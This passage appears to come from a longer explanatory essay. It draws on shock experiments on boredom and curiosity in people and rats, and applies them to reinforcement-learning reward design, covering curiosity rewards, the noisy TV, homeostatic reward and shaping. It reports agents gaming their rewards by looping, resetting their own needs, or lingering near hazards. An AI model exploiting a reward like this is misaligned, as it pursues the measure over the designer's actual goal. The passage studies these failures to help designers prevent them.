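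The condition also predicts how many shocks people should take. If the boredom returns in full after k minutes, a shock that was worth taking once is worth taking again, so in 15 minutes a person should take either about 15/k shocks or none. If each shock brought two minutes of relief, a person would take seven or eight. The man who took 190 shocks averaged one every 4.7 seconds, which would fit if each shock relieved his boredom for only a few seconds. But most of the others who shocked themselves did it only once or twice. For boredom to explain that, one short shock would have to keep a person occupied for seven minutes or more. Curiosity fits better, because one or two shocks would satisfy it.

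When several shocks are available, the gain per minute from each is b − s/k. A bored person should therefore keep choosing the shock that causes the least pain per minute of relief, which may not be the mildest. For example, a shock that causes 2 units of pain and occupies someone for four minutes is better than one that causes 1 unit and occupies them for one minute.

### A choice of shocks

In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) gave 254 people such a choice across four experiments. They first adjusted the shock for each person until it was slightly painful, then made it 30% stronger, so it was more certain than in Wilson's study that the shock hurt. In the first experiment, participants sat alone for 15 minutes with four buttons, which gave a mild shock, the familiar shock, a strong shock or a shock of random strength.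 Of 70 people, 62 shocked themselves, and most of them tried every kind.

In the second experiment, participants felt all the shocks beforehand, and the share who then took at least one fell from 89% to 80%. Eder and colleagues see the fall as a sign that curiosity motivates people to take shocks, because these participants had less left to find out. However, sampling error in the two groups could explain a fall this small.

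The third experiment replaced the random button with one that did nothing. If people only wanted something to do, they could have pressed that. Yet 88% still gave themselves shocks:

| Button | Median presses in 15 minutes |
|---|---|
| No shock | 6.5 |
| Mild shock | 13.5 |
| Familiar shock | 7.5 |
| Strong shock | 5.5 |

Eder and colleagues argue that people who wanted to escape from thinking should have chosen the least unpleasant button. This does not quite follow, because a button that does nothing is hardly a distraction. Its k may be close to zero, in which case it would bring a bored person no relief, even though it is painless. Eder and colleagues themselves suggest that people may have found the strong shocks more distracting. The boredom explanation cannot easily explain why people kept switching between buttons when they should have settled on the best one, which looks more like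 exploration.

The timing is also hard to explain as a result of boredom. In the third experiment, people waited 47 seconds on average before their first press. They pressed most in the first few minutes and less as time went on. Boredom should increase during a quarter of an hour in an empty room, so if it were the cause, people should have shocked themselves more often as time went on.

In the fourth experiment, 91 people sat for six minutes with a single shock button. A screen reminded one group of pleasant thoughts they had listed earlier, another of unpleasant ones, and a third of nothing in particular. The pleasant thoughts improved people's mood, but about the same number of people in each group shocked themselves. This is evidence against the idea that people used the shocks to escape bad thoughts. The experiment is a weaker test of the role of boredom, because the three groups did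 not differ reliably in how bored they were.

Orne and Scheibe's criticism also applies to these experiments. Participants who see four large labelled buttons in an otherwise empty room may infer that the researcher wants them pressed. Eder and colleagues told participants that they did not have to press the buttons, and excluded a few who had misunderstood, but people can know that pressing is optional and still feel that they are expected to do it.

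### Comparing a dull hour with an interesting one

To test whether boredom makes people shock themselves, researchers have to vary people's boredom and keep the shock button the same. In *Eating and inflicting pain out of boredom* (2015), the Maastricht psychologists Remco Havermans, Linda Vancleef and Chantal Nederkoorn did this with a documentary about the memory researcher Eric Kandel. Thirty participants came for two sessions. In one they watched an hour of the film, and in the other they watched a short clip of Kandel playing tennis on repeat for an hour.

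Participants gave themselves more shocks when bored. In a parallel experiment that offered chocolate instead of shocks, participants also ate more when bored. Havermans and colleagues conclude that bored people want a break in the monotony more than a reward. This is better evidence than Wilson's study that boredom leads people to shock themselves. Each person had the same shock button in both sessions, so curiosity about it cannot explain the difference on its own, though an interesting film probably leaves people less time to wonder about the button.

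A later experiment tested whether any unpleasant state would have the same effect. Jarrett (2016), in *Is monotony worse than melancholy?*, describes how Nederkoorn and her colleagues divided 69 students into three groups, which watched either the documentary, the tennis clip on repeat, or a sad film about a girl who needed a bone marrow transplant. The students could choose the strength of their shocks, up to a level that was painful but not dangerous. After an hour, the bored group had taken more shocks than the documentary group, and their strongest shocks were stronger on average. The sad group did not differ from the documentary group, so feeling bad was not enough to make people shock themselves more.

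The effect was largest in students who had harmed themselves in the past. When bored, they took just over 20 shocks in the hour on average, compared with fewer than 2 during the documentary. In this group the difference was already clear after 15 minutes. Jarrett reports the researchers' cautions that the sample was small and non-clinical, and that the students had no other way to distract themselves.

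The increase in the number of shocks fits the condition b·k > s, but the increase in their strength needs a further assumption. If a person can repeat a shock whenever boredom returns, the best shock is the one with the lowest s/k, however bored the person is. Choosing stronger shocks makes sense if a shock gives less relief each time it is repeated, so that a bored person eventually needs a stronger one. This is plausible, but the published totals are not enough to confirm it.

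The experiments suggest that people shock themselves more out of curiosity in the first few minutes and more out of boredom late in a dull hour. This is an inference from separate studies that used different shocks and different rooms. A direct test would need to record when people shock themselves during both a long dull period and a long interesting one.

They would also need to offer a harmless alternative that is as absorbing as the shock, to find out whether the pain is part of the attraction or people only tolerate it for the distraction. The chocolate and the shocks might have provided that test, but participants never had both at once. Eder and colleagues' dead button was harmless but not absorbing. Nobody has measured b, k and s on the same scale. Wilson's $5 question puts a price on the shock, but he did not ask the students what they would pay for a minute's relief from boredom.

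### Variety matters more than quantity

The repeated tennis clip supplied plenty of light and sound, but its lack of variety bored people enough to make them press the button. Havermans and colleagues make the same point with the story of Sister Bertken, a nun who in 1457 had herself walled into a cell of about fifteen square metres in a Utrecht church and lived there for 57 years. Her life was sparse, but she could follow the services, spin, weave, write songs and talk to visitors who came for advice.

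Rats show something similar. In a maze with a left and a right arm, they tend to alternate between the two. If an experimenter repeatedly forces them to turn right and then lets them choose, they go left for a long time. Murray Glanzer, who studied this in the 1950s, suggested that the rats had become satiated with the right arm.

Studies of food suggest that bored people are also selective about what they use to relieve boredom. *Eaten up by boredom* (Moynihan, van Tilburg and colleagues, 2015) found that boredom increased consumption of exciting foods but not of unexciting healthy ones. In one of its experiments, described in PsyPost's *Finding meaning in food*, 44 people watched either a dull video about fish farming or a sad one about dolphins. The bored group ate more sweets and cherry tomatoes than the sad group, but no more crackers, which have a small k in the model. In an older study,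 people did eat more crackers during a monotonous writing task, but they had nothing else to eat.

Repetition does not bore everyone, though. In 1927 Anitra Karsten had people recite the same poem until they stammered and went hoarse, but their voices were clear again when they complained to her about the task. A few people could keep going for hours, including one who had challenged himself to see if he could go on forever. Unemployed participants, who were glad of the money, did not seem to tire of the work either. Havermans and colleagues take this as a sign that repetition becomes boring only when it seems pointless, but they say researchers still have to test whether giving a task a purpose prevents boredom. The McGill studies count against a simple version of this idea, because good pay did not keep those students in the cubicle.

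Prisoners in solitary confinement face monotony and isolation, and some injure themselves. Havermans and colleagues cite a 2014 study that links such injuries with isolation and quotes inmates who would "do anything to escape these settings". Not all of these prisoners are looking for stimulation. An injury that gets a prisoner moved to a hospital ends the bad conditions altogether, as the pit did for the robot. One that only interrupts the monotony for a few minutes is closer to the shocks in the laboratory. Books or a radio might be enough for a prisoner who lacks stimulation, but not for one who wants to get out.

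The same distinction matters for an artificial agent. A designer who wants the agent to avoid monotony can subtract b for every dull step or add b for every varied one. Either way, the agent gains from a harmful event that counts as variety when b·k exceeds the reward lost through the harm. But if the task can end, the penalty for dull steps may also lead the agent to end it early, as it did in the corridor.

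## Curiosity: seeking harm because its outcome is unknown

People who shocked themselves in an empty room may have been bored or curious about what would happen. A shock can relieve an agent's boredom even if the agent already knows what to expect. A curious agent gains from a shock because it reduces the agent's uncertainty, so the gain shrinks as the agent learns.

We can measure uncertainty in bits, where learning the result of a fair coin toss resolves one bit. Suppose an agent gains 3 points for each bit it resolves and loses 4 for each shock. If it clicks a pen that gives a shock half the time, it resolves one bit and loses 2 points on average, for a net gain of 1. If it clicks a pen that always gives a shock, it learns nothing and loses 4 points. If it clicks a pen that never gives a shock, it neither gains nor loses points. The agent should therefore choose the uncertain pen over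 the harmless one.

When every shock is the same, we can tell the two motives apart by watching whether the agent stops for good once it knows what the shock is like. This test is harder to apply when the outcome is random, because the agent learns something new from each press. An experimenter could then announce each outcome in advance and see whether the agent stops pressing.

Curiosity also seems to be rewarding in itself, rather than a habit animals learn because exploring leads to food. Singh and colleagues point out that children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned such a link. A learned reward loses its effect unless it keeps leading to the original one, but the chance to explore remains rewarding.

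### Pens that may or may not give a shock

Hsee and Ruan (2016), in *The Pandora Effect*, tested whether uncertainty alone makes people expose themselves to unpleasant things. The Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes* describes the four experiments. In the first, 54 students waited for what they thought was the real task. The experimenters told them they could pass the time by clicking ten pens, supposedly left over from another study. Some students saw five pens with red stickers, which gave a shock, and five with green stickers, which did not. The others saw ten pens with yellow stickers and learned only that some had batteries.

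Students with yellow pens clicked about five of them on average. Students who knew which pens were live clicked about three, one green and two red. In a second study, each student had ten pens of every colour, and students again clicked more of the uncertain yellow ones. The second study is better evidence because the same students chose among all the colours.

Both groups in the first study had the same dull wait, so boredom could explain the difference only if an uncertain pen is also a better distraction, which would give it a larger k in the boredom model. But curiosity about which pens were live cannot explain why students with labelled pens clicked twice as many red pens as green ones. They may have wondered what the shock felt like, or liked the jolt. *Shared Neural Mechanisms for the Evaluation of Intense Sensory Stimulation* investigated how people value the chance of a mild electric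 shock, and how this varies with their taste for intense stimulation.

In the third experiment, participants saw 48 buttons that each played the sound of either running water or fingernails on a chalkboard. Those whose buttons were mostly marked with a question mark clicked about 39, and those whose buttons mostly named the sound clicked about 28. People who clicked more felt worse afterwards. In the fourth experiment, people could uncover blurred pictures of unpleasant insects, and they uncovered fewer if they first had to predict how they would feel.

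Hsee and Ruan conclude that people want to resolve uncertainty regardless of the consequences. The insect experiment suggests a slightly weaker conclusion, that curious people give the consequences too little weight until something makes them think ahead. The pen experiment also doesn't quite meet the stopping test, because after one live pen a student knows what the shock feels like but still doesn't know which other pens are live. If the experimenter identified the live pens halfway through, a curious student should slow down to the rate of the students with labelled pens.

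### Risking a shock for the secret of a magic trick

With the pens, the shock is part of what people are curious about. In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) separated the shock from the object of curiosity by having participants risk a shock for unrelated information. Participants watched a magic trick, rated how curious they were about its secret, and saw a wheel that showed their chance of winning a gamble, between 16.7% and 83.3%. If they gambled and won, they might see the secret. If they gambled and lost, they expected a shock at the end of the session. They had already felt a sample shock and wore the electrodes throughout. On other trials the prize was food, and participants had come hungry.

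The 32 people in the first experiment gambled less often as the risk of a shock rose, so they were tolerating the shock rather than seeking it. But they gambled more often when they were more curious. In the statistical model, each one-unit rise in the rating roughly tripled the odds of gambling, for both tricks and food.

People apparently saw the risk accurately and took it anyway. Lau and colleagues tested whether curiosity made the risk look smaller by asking another 29 people to estimate their chances before they decided. A model in which curiosity had no effect on the estimates fitted better than one in which it did, by a factor of more than 170.

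A further 61 people did the task in a brain scanner, about half of them with trivia questions in place of magic tricks. When people went on to gamble, their nucleus accumbens was already more active as the trick, question or food appeared. The accumbens is part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to process reward. As they decided to gamble, the accumbens, another part of the striatum called the caudate nucleus, and dopamine-producing areas of the midbrain were all more active. The pattern was much the same for knowledge and food. PsyPost's *Neuroscientists identify brain regions that drive curiosity for what might have been* describes a later study that also found more activity in the caudate and the dopamine-producing regions when people chose to learn what they had missed.

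These findings bear on whether people are curious because knowledge attracts them or because ignorance feels unpleasant. If ignorance is unpleasant, curiosity resembles boredom, because in both cases the agent acts to end a penalty. Lau and colleagues favour the first explanation, but they did not ask people how their curiosity felt. They also caution that the striatum does more than process reward, so its activity cannot settle the question.

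The evidence for the behaviour itself is stronger. *The seductive lure of curiosity* (FitzGibbon, Lau and Murayama) reviews studies in which people pay for information they cannot use, risk electric shocks for it, or ask for information that upsets them.

### Choosing the shock that comes with a warning

Rats will also accept more pain in exchange for information. In the early 1970s, the psychologist Pietro Badia and colleagues let rats choose between shocks that followed a signal and shocks that came without one. The rats could not avoid either kind, but they chose the signalled shocks even when these were longer or stronger.

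An ordinary reward learner would not do this. If a warning changes nothing about the shocks, it does not change the return, so the learner should be indifferent when the shocks are equal and refuse the warning when it comes with a worse shock. To reproduce the rats' choice, a designer has to add something. Seligman and Binik, in *Safety Signal Hypothesis*, compare three candidates:

- The rat can prepare for a signalled shock, for instance by bracing itself, so that the shock hurts less.
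- The rat can relax while there is no warning, because the silence means that it is safe.
- The rat finds uncertainty unpleasant in itself and wants less of it.

Safety could be worth a great deal. Suppose fear costs f per minute, shocks arrive every T minutes, and a warning starts w minutes before each one. Without warnings the rat is afraid the whole time, at a cost of f·T per shock. With them it is afraid for only w minutes. It should therefore prefer the signalled shock as long as

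extra pain < f·(T − w).

If a minute of fear is as bad as 1 unit of pain, shocks come every 4 minutes and the warning lasts 0.1 minutes, the rat should accept up to 3.9 extra units of pain per shock to get the warning.

Seligman and Binik note that the safety and uncertainty explanations make very similar predictions. One way to distinguish them is to give rats an explicit safety signal as well as warnings. In a box with two sides, rats preferred a side with a safety signal to one with no signals, whether or not the first side also had warnings. When both sides had the safety signal, they preferred the side without warnings. This result favours the safety explanation, because an agent that only wanted more information would have no reason to avoid the warnings.

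Evidence from people gives this some support too. Grillon, Baas and colleagues, in *Anxious Responses to Predictable and Unpredictable Aversive Events*, found that people startled more in a setting with unpredictable shocks than in one with predictable shocks. Unpredictable blasts of air to the throat, which were unpleasant but milder than the shocks, had no such effect. So Badia's rats were probably seeking relief from fear, whereas the students with the pens were under no threat until they clicked.

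### Rewarding a machine for its own errors

Engineers add curiosity to a learning program because many tasks give almost no reward until the agent has finished them. One method is to reward the agent for what it fails to predict:

1. The agent observes its situation and chooses an action.
2. A second network, the world model, predicts what the agent will observe next.
3. The agent acts, and the program compares the prediction with what actually happened.
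4. The size of the error becomes the agent's intrinsic reward.
5. The world model trains on the new observation, so its error should be smaller next time.

The last step is meant to make familiar things boring so that the agent goes elsewhere. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents with this reward alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. In 75% of the Atari games, one version scored more points than an agent moving at random, although points were not part of the reward.

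Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, so these agents had no built-in reason to avoid dying. They still learned to avoid it, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. If dying had led somewhere new, they would have had an incentive to die.

The method fails when the environment contains something random. Suppose successive visits to a door give rewards of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 as the world model learns how the door behaves. A television showing random images gives 3 every time, because the model can't learn to predict them. After the first visit, the door always gives less reward than the television.

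Burda and colleagues tested this "noisy TV" in a maze of nine rooms, with a reward of +1 in the last room. Before the television was added, agents without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents usually learned to reach it every time. Adding the television and an action that changed the channel made learning drastically slower, although some agents still reached the goal consistently in the end. A button that gives shocks of random strength would attract a curious agent in the same way if the designer set the penalty for pain too low.

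One early remedy made the world model predict only features of the environment that the agent can affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this works for a television playing in the background but fails once the agent holds the remote control. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), Metoyer compares the remote control to a button that resets the agent's needs, since both let the agent produce its own reward.

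*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats the noisy TV as a case of reward hacking and suggests rewarding changes in the error instead of the error itself. If looking at the television raises the error from 1 to 3, the agent gains 2. It gains nothing by continuing to watch and loses 2 when it looks away, so its total reward is 0, ignoring discounting.

### Novelty, and the dance with the skulls

Another method rewards the agent for reaching situations it has rarely met. In a small world, the program can count visits to each state and give a reward of 1/√n for the nth visit, so the reward is 1 for the first visit, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. Simple counts don't work in a video game, because almost every screen is slightly different.

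*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) replaced the counts with two networks. The first has random settings that never change, and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers from the screens the agent has seen. It does well on familiar kinds of screen and badly on new ones, so its error measures novelty. The first network always gives the same numbers for the same screen, so the second network's target contains no randomness that could attract the agent.

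They tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of deadly obstacles where points are rare. The agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player, and its best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen averaged 400. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so the agent could never predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway, and its errors kept earning rewards, as they would in front of a noisy TV.

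Once the novelty-seeking agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in another game, Pitfall!. They tentatively suggest that dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

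Dangerous situations would then stay novel for longer because the agent gets less experience of them. A mistake near a skull kills the agent, so it sees far fewer screens there than in a safe corridor. Its reward for novelty therefore stays higher beside the skull after it has faded in the corridor.

It is less clear that the agent sought harm. Jumping over a skull is a near miss, and the agent may have been attracted to the danger while still avoiding death. However, the novelty reward also rose at several moments when the agent lost a life. The designers had let the novelty return continue past the end of a game, partly because an agent may become too cautious if dying ends all future novelty. This helped the agent explore more rooms, but it removed one reason to avoid risks. A designer could test the agent's motive by replacing the skull with a harmless object that is equally hard to reach.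 If the agent plays with that object just as much, it is attracted to rarity rather than danger.

Novelty rewards don't fully solve the noisy TV problem either. A television that flips between a few preset images soon becomes familiar, but BAMDP Shaping points out that an agent could stay forever in front of one that keeps showing new images.

### Rewarding learning instead of error

A curious agent that stopped once it knew the answer would need a reward for learning. The simplest version is the fall in the model's error after an update:

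reward = error before the update − error after the update.

With the earlier numbers, the door gives rewards of 4 − 2 = 2, then 1, then 0.5, and the television gives 3 − 3 = 0. The agent leaves the television at once, and the door when it has nothing more to learn from it. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both the error reward and this remedy in 1991.

It works less well in practice because the program usually measures both errors on the same observation. Suppose the model gives a coin a 0.5 chance of heads, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. The coin lands heads, and the model moves its prediction to 0.6. Its error on that toss falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the agent gets a reward of 0.1. The next toss is tails, so the prediction moves from 0.6 to 0.48 and the agent gets a reward of 0.12. The agent has earned a reward on both tosses without learning anything about the coin.

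Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, measured how much this matters. Their agent moved around a grid of 900 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid every cell always showed the same picture, and in the other half the pictures were random. After 35,000 steps, they tested how well the agent's world model predicted the fixed pictures:

| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error on fixed pictures |
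|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Novelty of the picture (random network) | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Novelty of the location (random network) | 2.22 |
| Error above the estimated noise level | 1.86 |

A model that guessed mid-gray for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07. The agent that sought prediction errors therefore learned essentially nothing about the fixed half. The agent that sought learning progress avoided this failure but still did worse than one that moved at random, although random movement works unusually well on an open grid with no obstacles.

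The last row shows Bhaskara and Wang's own method. It adds a network, the critic, that estimates how much error will remain at each cell once the world model has learned all it can, and it subtracts this estimate from the current error. The critic only has to learn how hard a picture is to predict, which is easier than learning the picture itself. By step 400, its estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the correct value. The agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half.

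*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) also replaces the single comparison with an estimate. Its program trains a separate network to predict the average error that the previous version of the world model would have made, and rewards the agent for making a smaller one. The agent explored more states in a 3D maze than agents using rival methods and scored higher in noisy Atari games, but the paper describes robust exploration around noisy TVs as an open problem. Bhaskara and Wang have tested their critic only on the grid.

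None of these improvements penalizes harm. An agent rewarded for learning should stop taking a shock once it can predict the effects, as we would expect a curious person to. But if each collision damages a robot in a new way, the robot may have a lot to learn from damaging itself. The designer still needs to penalize damage by more than the agent would be rewarded for learning from it.

### The dark room

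The opposite design is an agent that tries to avoid surprise. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed, as part of his free-energy principle, that all living things do something like this. The dark-room argument is an objection to that proposal:

1. An animal acts to keep its sensory input as unsurprising as possible.
2. Input is unsurprising when the animal can predict it.
3. In a dark, silent room nothing changes, so the animal can predict everything it senses.
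4. The animal should therefore find a dark room and stay there.
5. Most animals do not, so the first premise is wrong or leaves something out.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that the third premise leaves out what the animal expects. In the theory, the surprise of an input is −log p, where p is the probability the animal's model assigns to that input. An animal that expects food, movement and light will find a dark room very surprising. For example, if its model assigns a probability of 1/32 to an hour of darkness and 1/2 to an ordinary hour, the surprise is 5 bits in the dark and 1 bit outside. The animal should therefore leave the room, and only a creature adapted to dark rooms would want to stay.

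The reply works only if some of the animal's expectations survive any amount of contrary evidence. If the animal learns from hours of darkness until it gives darkness a probability of 1/2, the surprise falls to 1 bit, and its reason to leave weakens too. Friston and his co-authors can say that evolution fixed these expectations, which is plausible for hunger or body temperature. But an expectation that an animal holds against the evidence and acts to fulfil is very hard to distinguish from a desire.

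The philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2018 that attempts to explain motivation by prediction alone either fit the evidence badly or require impossible amounts of computation. Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone revived the dark-room problem in 2020. One worry is that appealing to an animal's expectations can explain any behaviour after the fact, because we can say that the animal expected whatever it sought. Anil Seth and colleagues answered Sun and Firestone that an animal which minimises surprise over the long run has to explore now to predict its surroundings later. This explains why the animal would explore, but not what it should do once there is little left to learn.

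The designer of a robot that minimises surprise has to give it a fixed expectation that its damage sensors will stay inactive. If the robot's model learned everything from experience, the robot could settle with its arm against a hot pipe, because the model would soon predict the constant damage signal perfectly and moving away would bring less predictable input. The fixed expectation does the same job as a target level in a homeostatic reward. Rewarding learning progress would avoid both the dark room and the noisy TV, since neither offers anything to learn, but it would not give the robot a reason to move its arm once it had learned what the pipe does.

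## Relief as a reward: when an agent gains by being hurt first

A designer might reward a robot both for moving its arm off a hot pipe and for looking after the arm afterwards. Reducing Suffering quotes the computer scientist Len Schubert on the risk of doing this. Schubert imagines a robot that learns only from positive rewards and gets a lot of pleasure from treating an injured leg with care until it heals. Such a robot "would probably try to get injured", because it cannot get that pleasure without an injury.

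Schubert considers three other designs:

- The robot enjoys noticing that it has escaped an injury. It will then look for danger, because it can't have a narrow escape without any.
- The robot is happier the safer it feels. It has no reason to look for danger, but Schubert asks what would stop it from neglecting an accidental injury.
- All the robot's feelings move up the scale until even the worst is mildly positive. If its behaviour does not change, an injured robot will still yell for help, so Schubert doubts that the pain has gone.

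The second design is more promising than Schubert suggests if the reward counts damage as well as danger. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 10 at every step with a healthy leg and 6 at every step with an injured one. It then loses 4 for each step it leaves the leg untreated and gains nothing by getting hurt. The original robot goes wrong because it is rewarded for healing but not penalized for getting injured.

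### Counting the injury as well as the repair

Homeostatic reward counts both changes. If Dₜ is the agent's drive at step t, then

reward = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁.

Suppose an injury raises the robot's drive from 0 to 4, and treatment brings it back to 0. The robot receives −4 and then +4, which add up to nothing. The same thing happens over any sequence of n steps, because every drive between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

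(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (Dₙ₋₁ − Dₙ) = D₀ − Dₙ.

Drive is a distance from a target, so it cannot fall below 0. The total reward therefore cannot exceed D₀, the drive the agent started with. A healthy robot starts with a drive of 0, so no number of injuries and repairs can give it a positive total reward.

With discounting, the drives in between no longer cancel completely. Each one counts against the agent when it arises and counts in the agent's favour one step later, when it is worth slightly less. The return is

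D₀ − (1 − γ)·(D₁ + γ·D₂ + … + γⁿ⁻²·Dₙ₋₁) − γⁿ⁻¹·Dₙ.

Every term after D₀ is subtracted, so the return still can't exceed D₀, and a detour through pain now lowers it. With γ = 0.9, a robot that goes straight from a drive of 4 to 0 gets a return of 4. If it first lets its drive rise to 6 and then reduces it to 0, it gets −2 + 0.9·6 = 3.4.

Metoyer proves that the cap applies to any behaviour and any discount factor up to 1, even when needs grow on their own, because the agent loses reward as they grow. In Metoyer's tasks the starting drive was 0.75, so an agent that kept dropping a key and picking it up again could not get a return above 0.75 from its needs.

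A learner can still behave badly when its return is capped. Some of Metoyer's agents learned to pick up the key repeatedly when their needs grew quickly, even though this satisfied only one need while the other two rose to their maximum. Their returns averaged about −0.94. Other agents failed at their task once they could reset their own needs directly.

### What Keramati and Gutkin proved

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) introduced the theory of homeostatic reward. It treats an animal's internal state as a point in a space with one axis for each regulated variable, such as glucose or body temperature, and drive as the distance from that point to the target. Among all paths that end at the target, the one with the highest return also has the lowest discounted sum of drives, as long as γ is below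 1. This follows from the formula above, since the last drive is 0 and D₀ is the same for every path. An animal that seeks reward therefore also keeps itself healthy.

Keramati and Gutkin suggest one reason why animals discount future rewards. Without discounting, an animal can make up for any rise in drive by lowering it later, so a path through extreme hunger scores as well as a short one. In their theory, discounting protects the animal from taking such harmful paths, although in other settings it makes an agent short-sighted.

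They also predict that an animal offered one outcome that lowers its drive and another that raises it will take the relief first, whereas Schubert's robot would take the harm first. If the animal starts at a drive of 4, each outcome changes its drive by 2, and the second reward is discounted by a factor of 0.9, then relief first returns 2 − 0.9·2 = 0.2 and harm first returns −2 + 0.9·2 = −0.2.

The proof assumes that the target stays fixed, that the animal knows its internal state, and that it estimates without bias how much each outcome will help. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals like saccharin because its taste leads them to overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. A robot could make the same mistake about repairs. If a repair station fixes 4 units of damage but the robot estimates that it fixes 6, an injury followed by a repair returns −4 + 0.9·6 = +1.4.

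Adding a bonus for the treatment itself has a similar effect. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a constant T to the reward for eating, regardless of hunger, and their simulated agent then eats past its target. If we add T to the reward for repairing a leg, the robot gains from an injury of 4 when 0.9·(4 + T) > 4, or when T is above about 0.44. So Schubert's problem can return even when the robot is fully penalized for its injury, if it also gets a reward for the repair itself.

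### The bicycle that rode in circles

Engineers met the same problem when they began giving learning programs extra rewards for progress, which is called reward shaping. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their result that the program rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. It earned reward on part of each circle and lost none on the way back.

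Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F = γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(present state)

to the reward for each move. Whatever potential the designer chooses, the best behaviour stays the same. Ng and his co-authors also traced some well-known shaping faults to rewards that did not have this form. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a useful clarification: single steps in a loop may still earn a positive reward, but no agent can raise its return by going round.

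If the potential is minus the drive, the shaping reward F becomes Dₜ − γ·Dₜ₊₁. Homeostatic reward is therefore F minus a small penalty of (1 − γ)·Dₜ₊₁. If γ = 0.9 and an agent suffers an injury of 4 and then repairs it, the shaping rewards are −3.6 and +4, for a discounted return of −3.6 + 0.9·4 = 0. The homeostatic rewards are −4 and +4, for a return of −0.4. Shaping is meant to guide a learner without changing what is best, so shaping alone leaves the agent indifferent to an injury it can repair. A designer who wants the agent to avoid injury needs the extra penalty.

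Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested both kinds of reward on agents that had to cross a small grid with a wall or a line of lava in the way. In 20 runs, the agents received a bonus for getting closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away. None of them learned the task, and the trained agents looped in almost every episode. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares gave a return of about 2, comparable to the return for reaching the goal. When they used the same distances in the form that Ng and his co-authors proposed, the agents learned the task at least partly in 17 of 20 runs.

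The correct form had a different side effect. The theorem requires the potential to be 0 wherever an episode ends, including in the lava. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava therefore earned about +0.5 in shaping, while the best step forward earned about +0.12. Inexperienced agents died more often with this shaping. In one version of the task, lava ended 53% of early training episodes with it and 23% without it. Dying was still never the best plan overall, because the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether an agent dies or reaches the goal.

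Homeostatic reward raises the same issue if a designer sets the drive to 0 at death, because dying then counts as complete relief. A robot with a drive of 4 would get a reward of 4 by dying at once, but only 0.9²·4 = 3.24 from a repair that takes effect on the third step. If the drive stays at 4 when the robot dies, dying brings no reward.

### When a cycle of injury and repair pays

We can now say how unequal the two halves of the reward have to be before an agent gains by hurting itself. Suppose an injury raises drive by x, and relief comes k steps later and lowers it by the same amount. The designer multiplies rises in drive by a weight a and falls by a weight b. Counted from the moment of injury, the cycle returns

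b·x·γᵏ − a·x,

so it pays when

b·γᵏ > a.

The size of the injury cancels out of the condition. It affects how much the agent gains or loses, but not whether the cycle pays. For an injury of 4 and γ = 0.9:

| Weight on the rise (a) | Weight on the fall (b) | Steps until relief (k) | Return from one cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | +1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | +0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 | −0.09 |
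| 1 | 1.2 | 1 | +0.32 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | +3.6 |

The last row covers Schubert's robot and the bicycle, where the agent receives no penalty for the first half of the cycle. When γ is below 1, equal weights are always safe, and so is any design that weights injury more than relief. But the margin can be small. With γ = 0.99 and relief on the next step, the agent makes a net gain from the cycle if the weight on relief is just over 1% higher than the weight on injury. A higher γ also lets the agent gain from later relief. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, an agent with γ = 0.99 gains from an injury if relief comes within 68 steps, compared with 6 steps for an agent with γ = 0.9.

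A designer can create unequal weights by accident. Suppose the program limits every reward to between −1 and +1 to keep learning stable. A sudden injury of 4 units then gives the agent a reward of only −1, but if the leg heals by 1 unit per step, the agent receives +1 four times. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total for the cycle is about +2.1. A sensor that responds slowly to damage or misses part of it would have a similar effect.

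An agent that has learned to gain reward overall by getting hurt and then recovering will pass the test for seeking a negative stimulus, because it works to get an injury that it could avoid. If we prevent the injury, its effort should stop whether it wanted the injury or the relief, because it loses both. To find out which it wants, we can keep the injury and remove the reward for recovery. An agent that wanted the relief will stop hurting itself once it learns that no relief follows.

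### Would an agent lower its own expectations?

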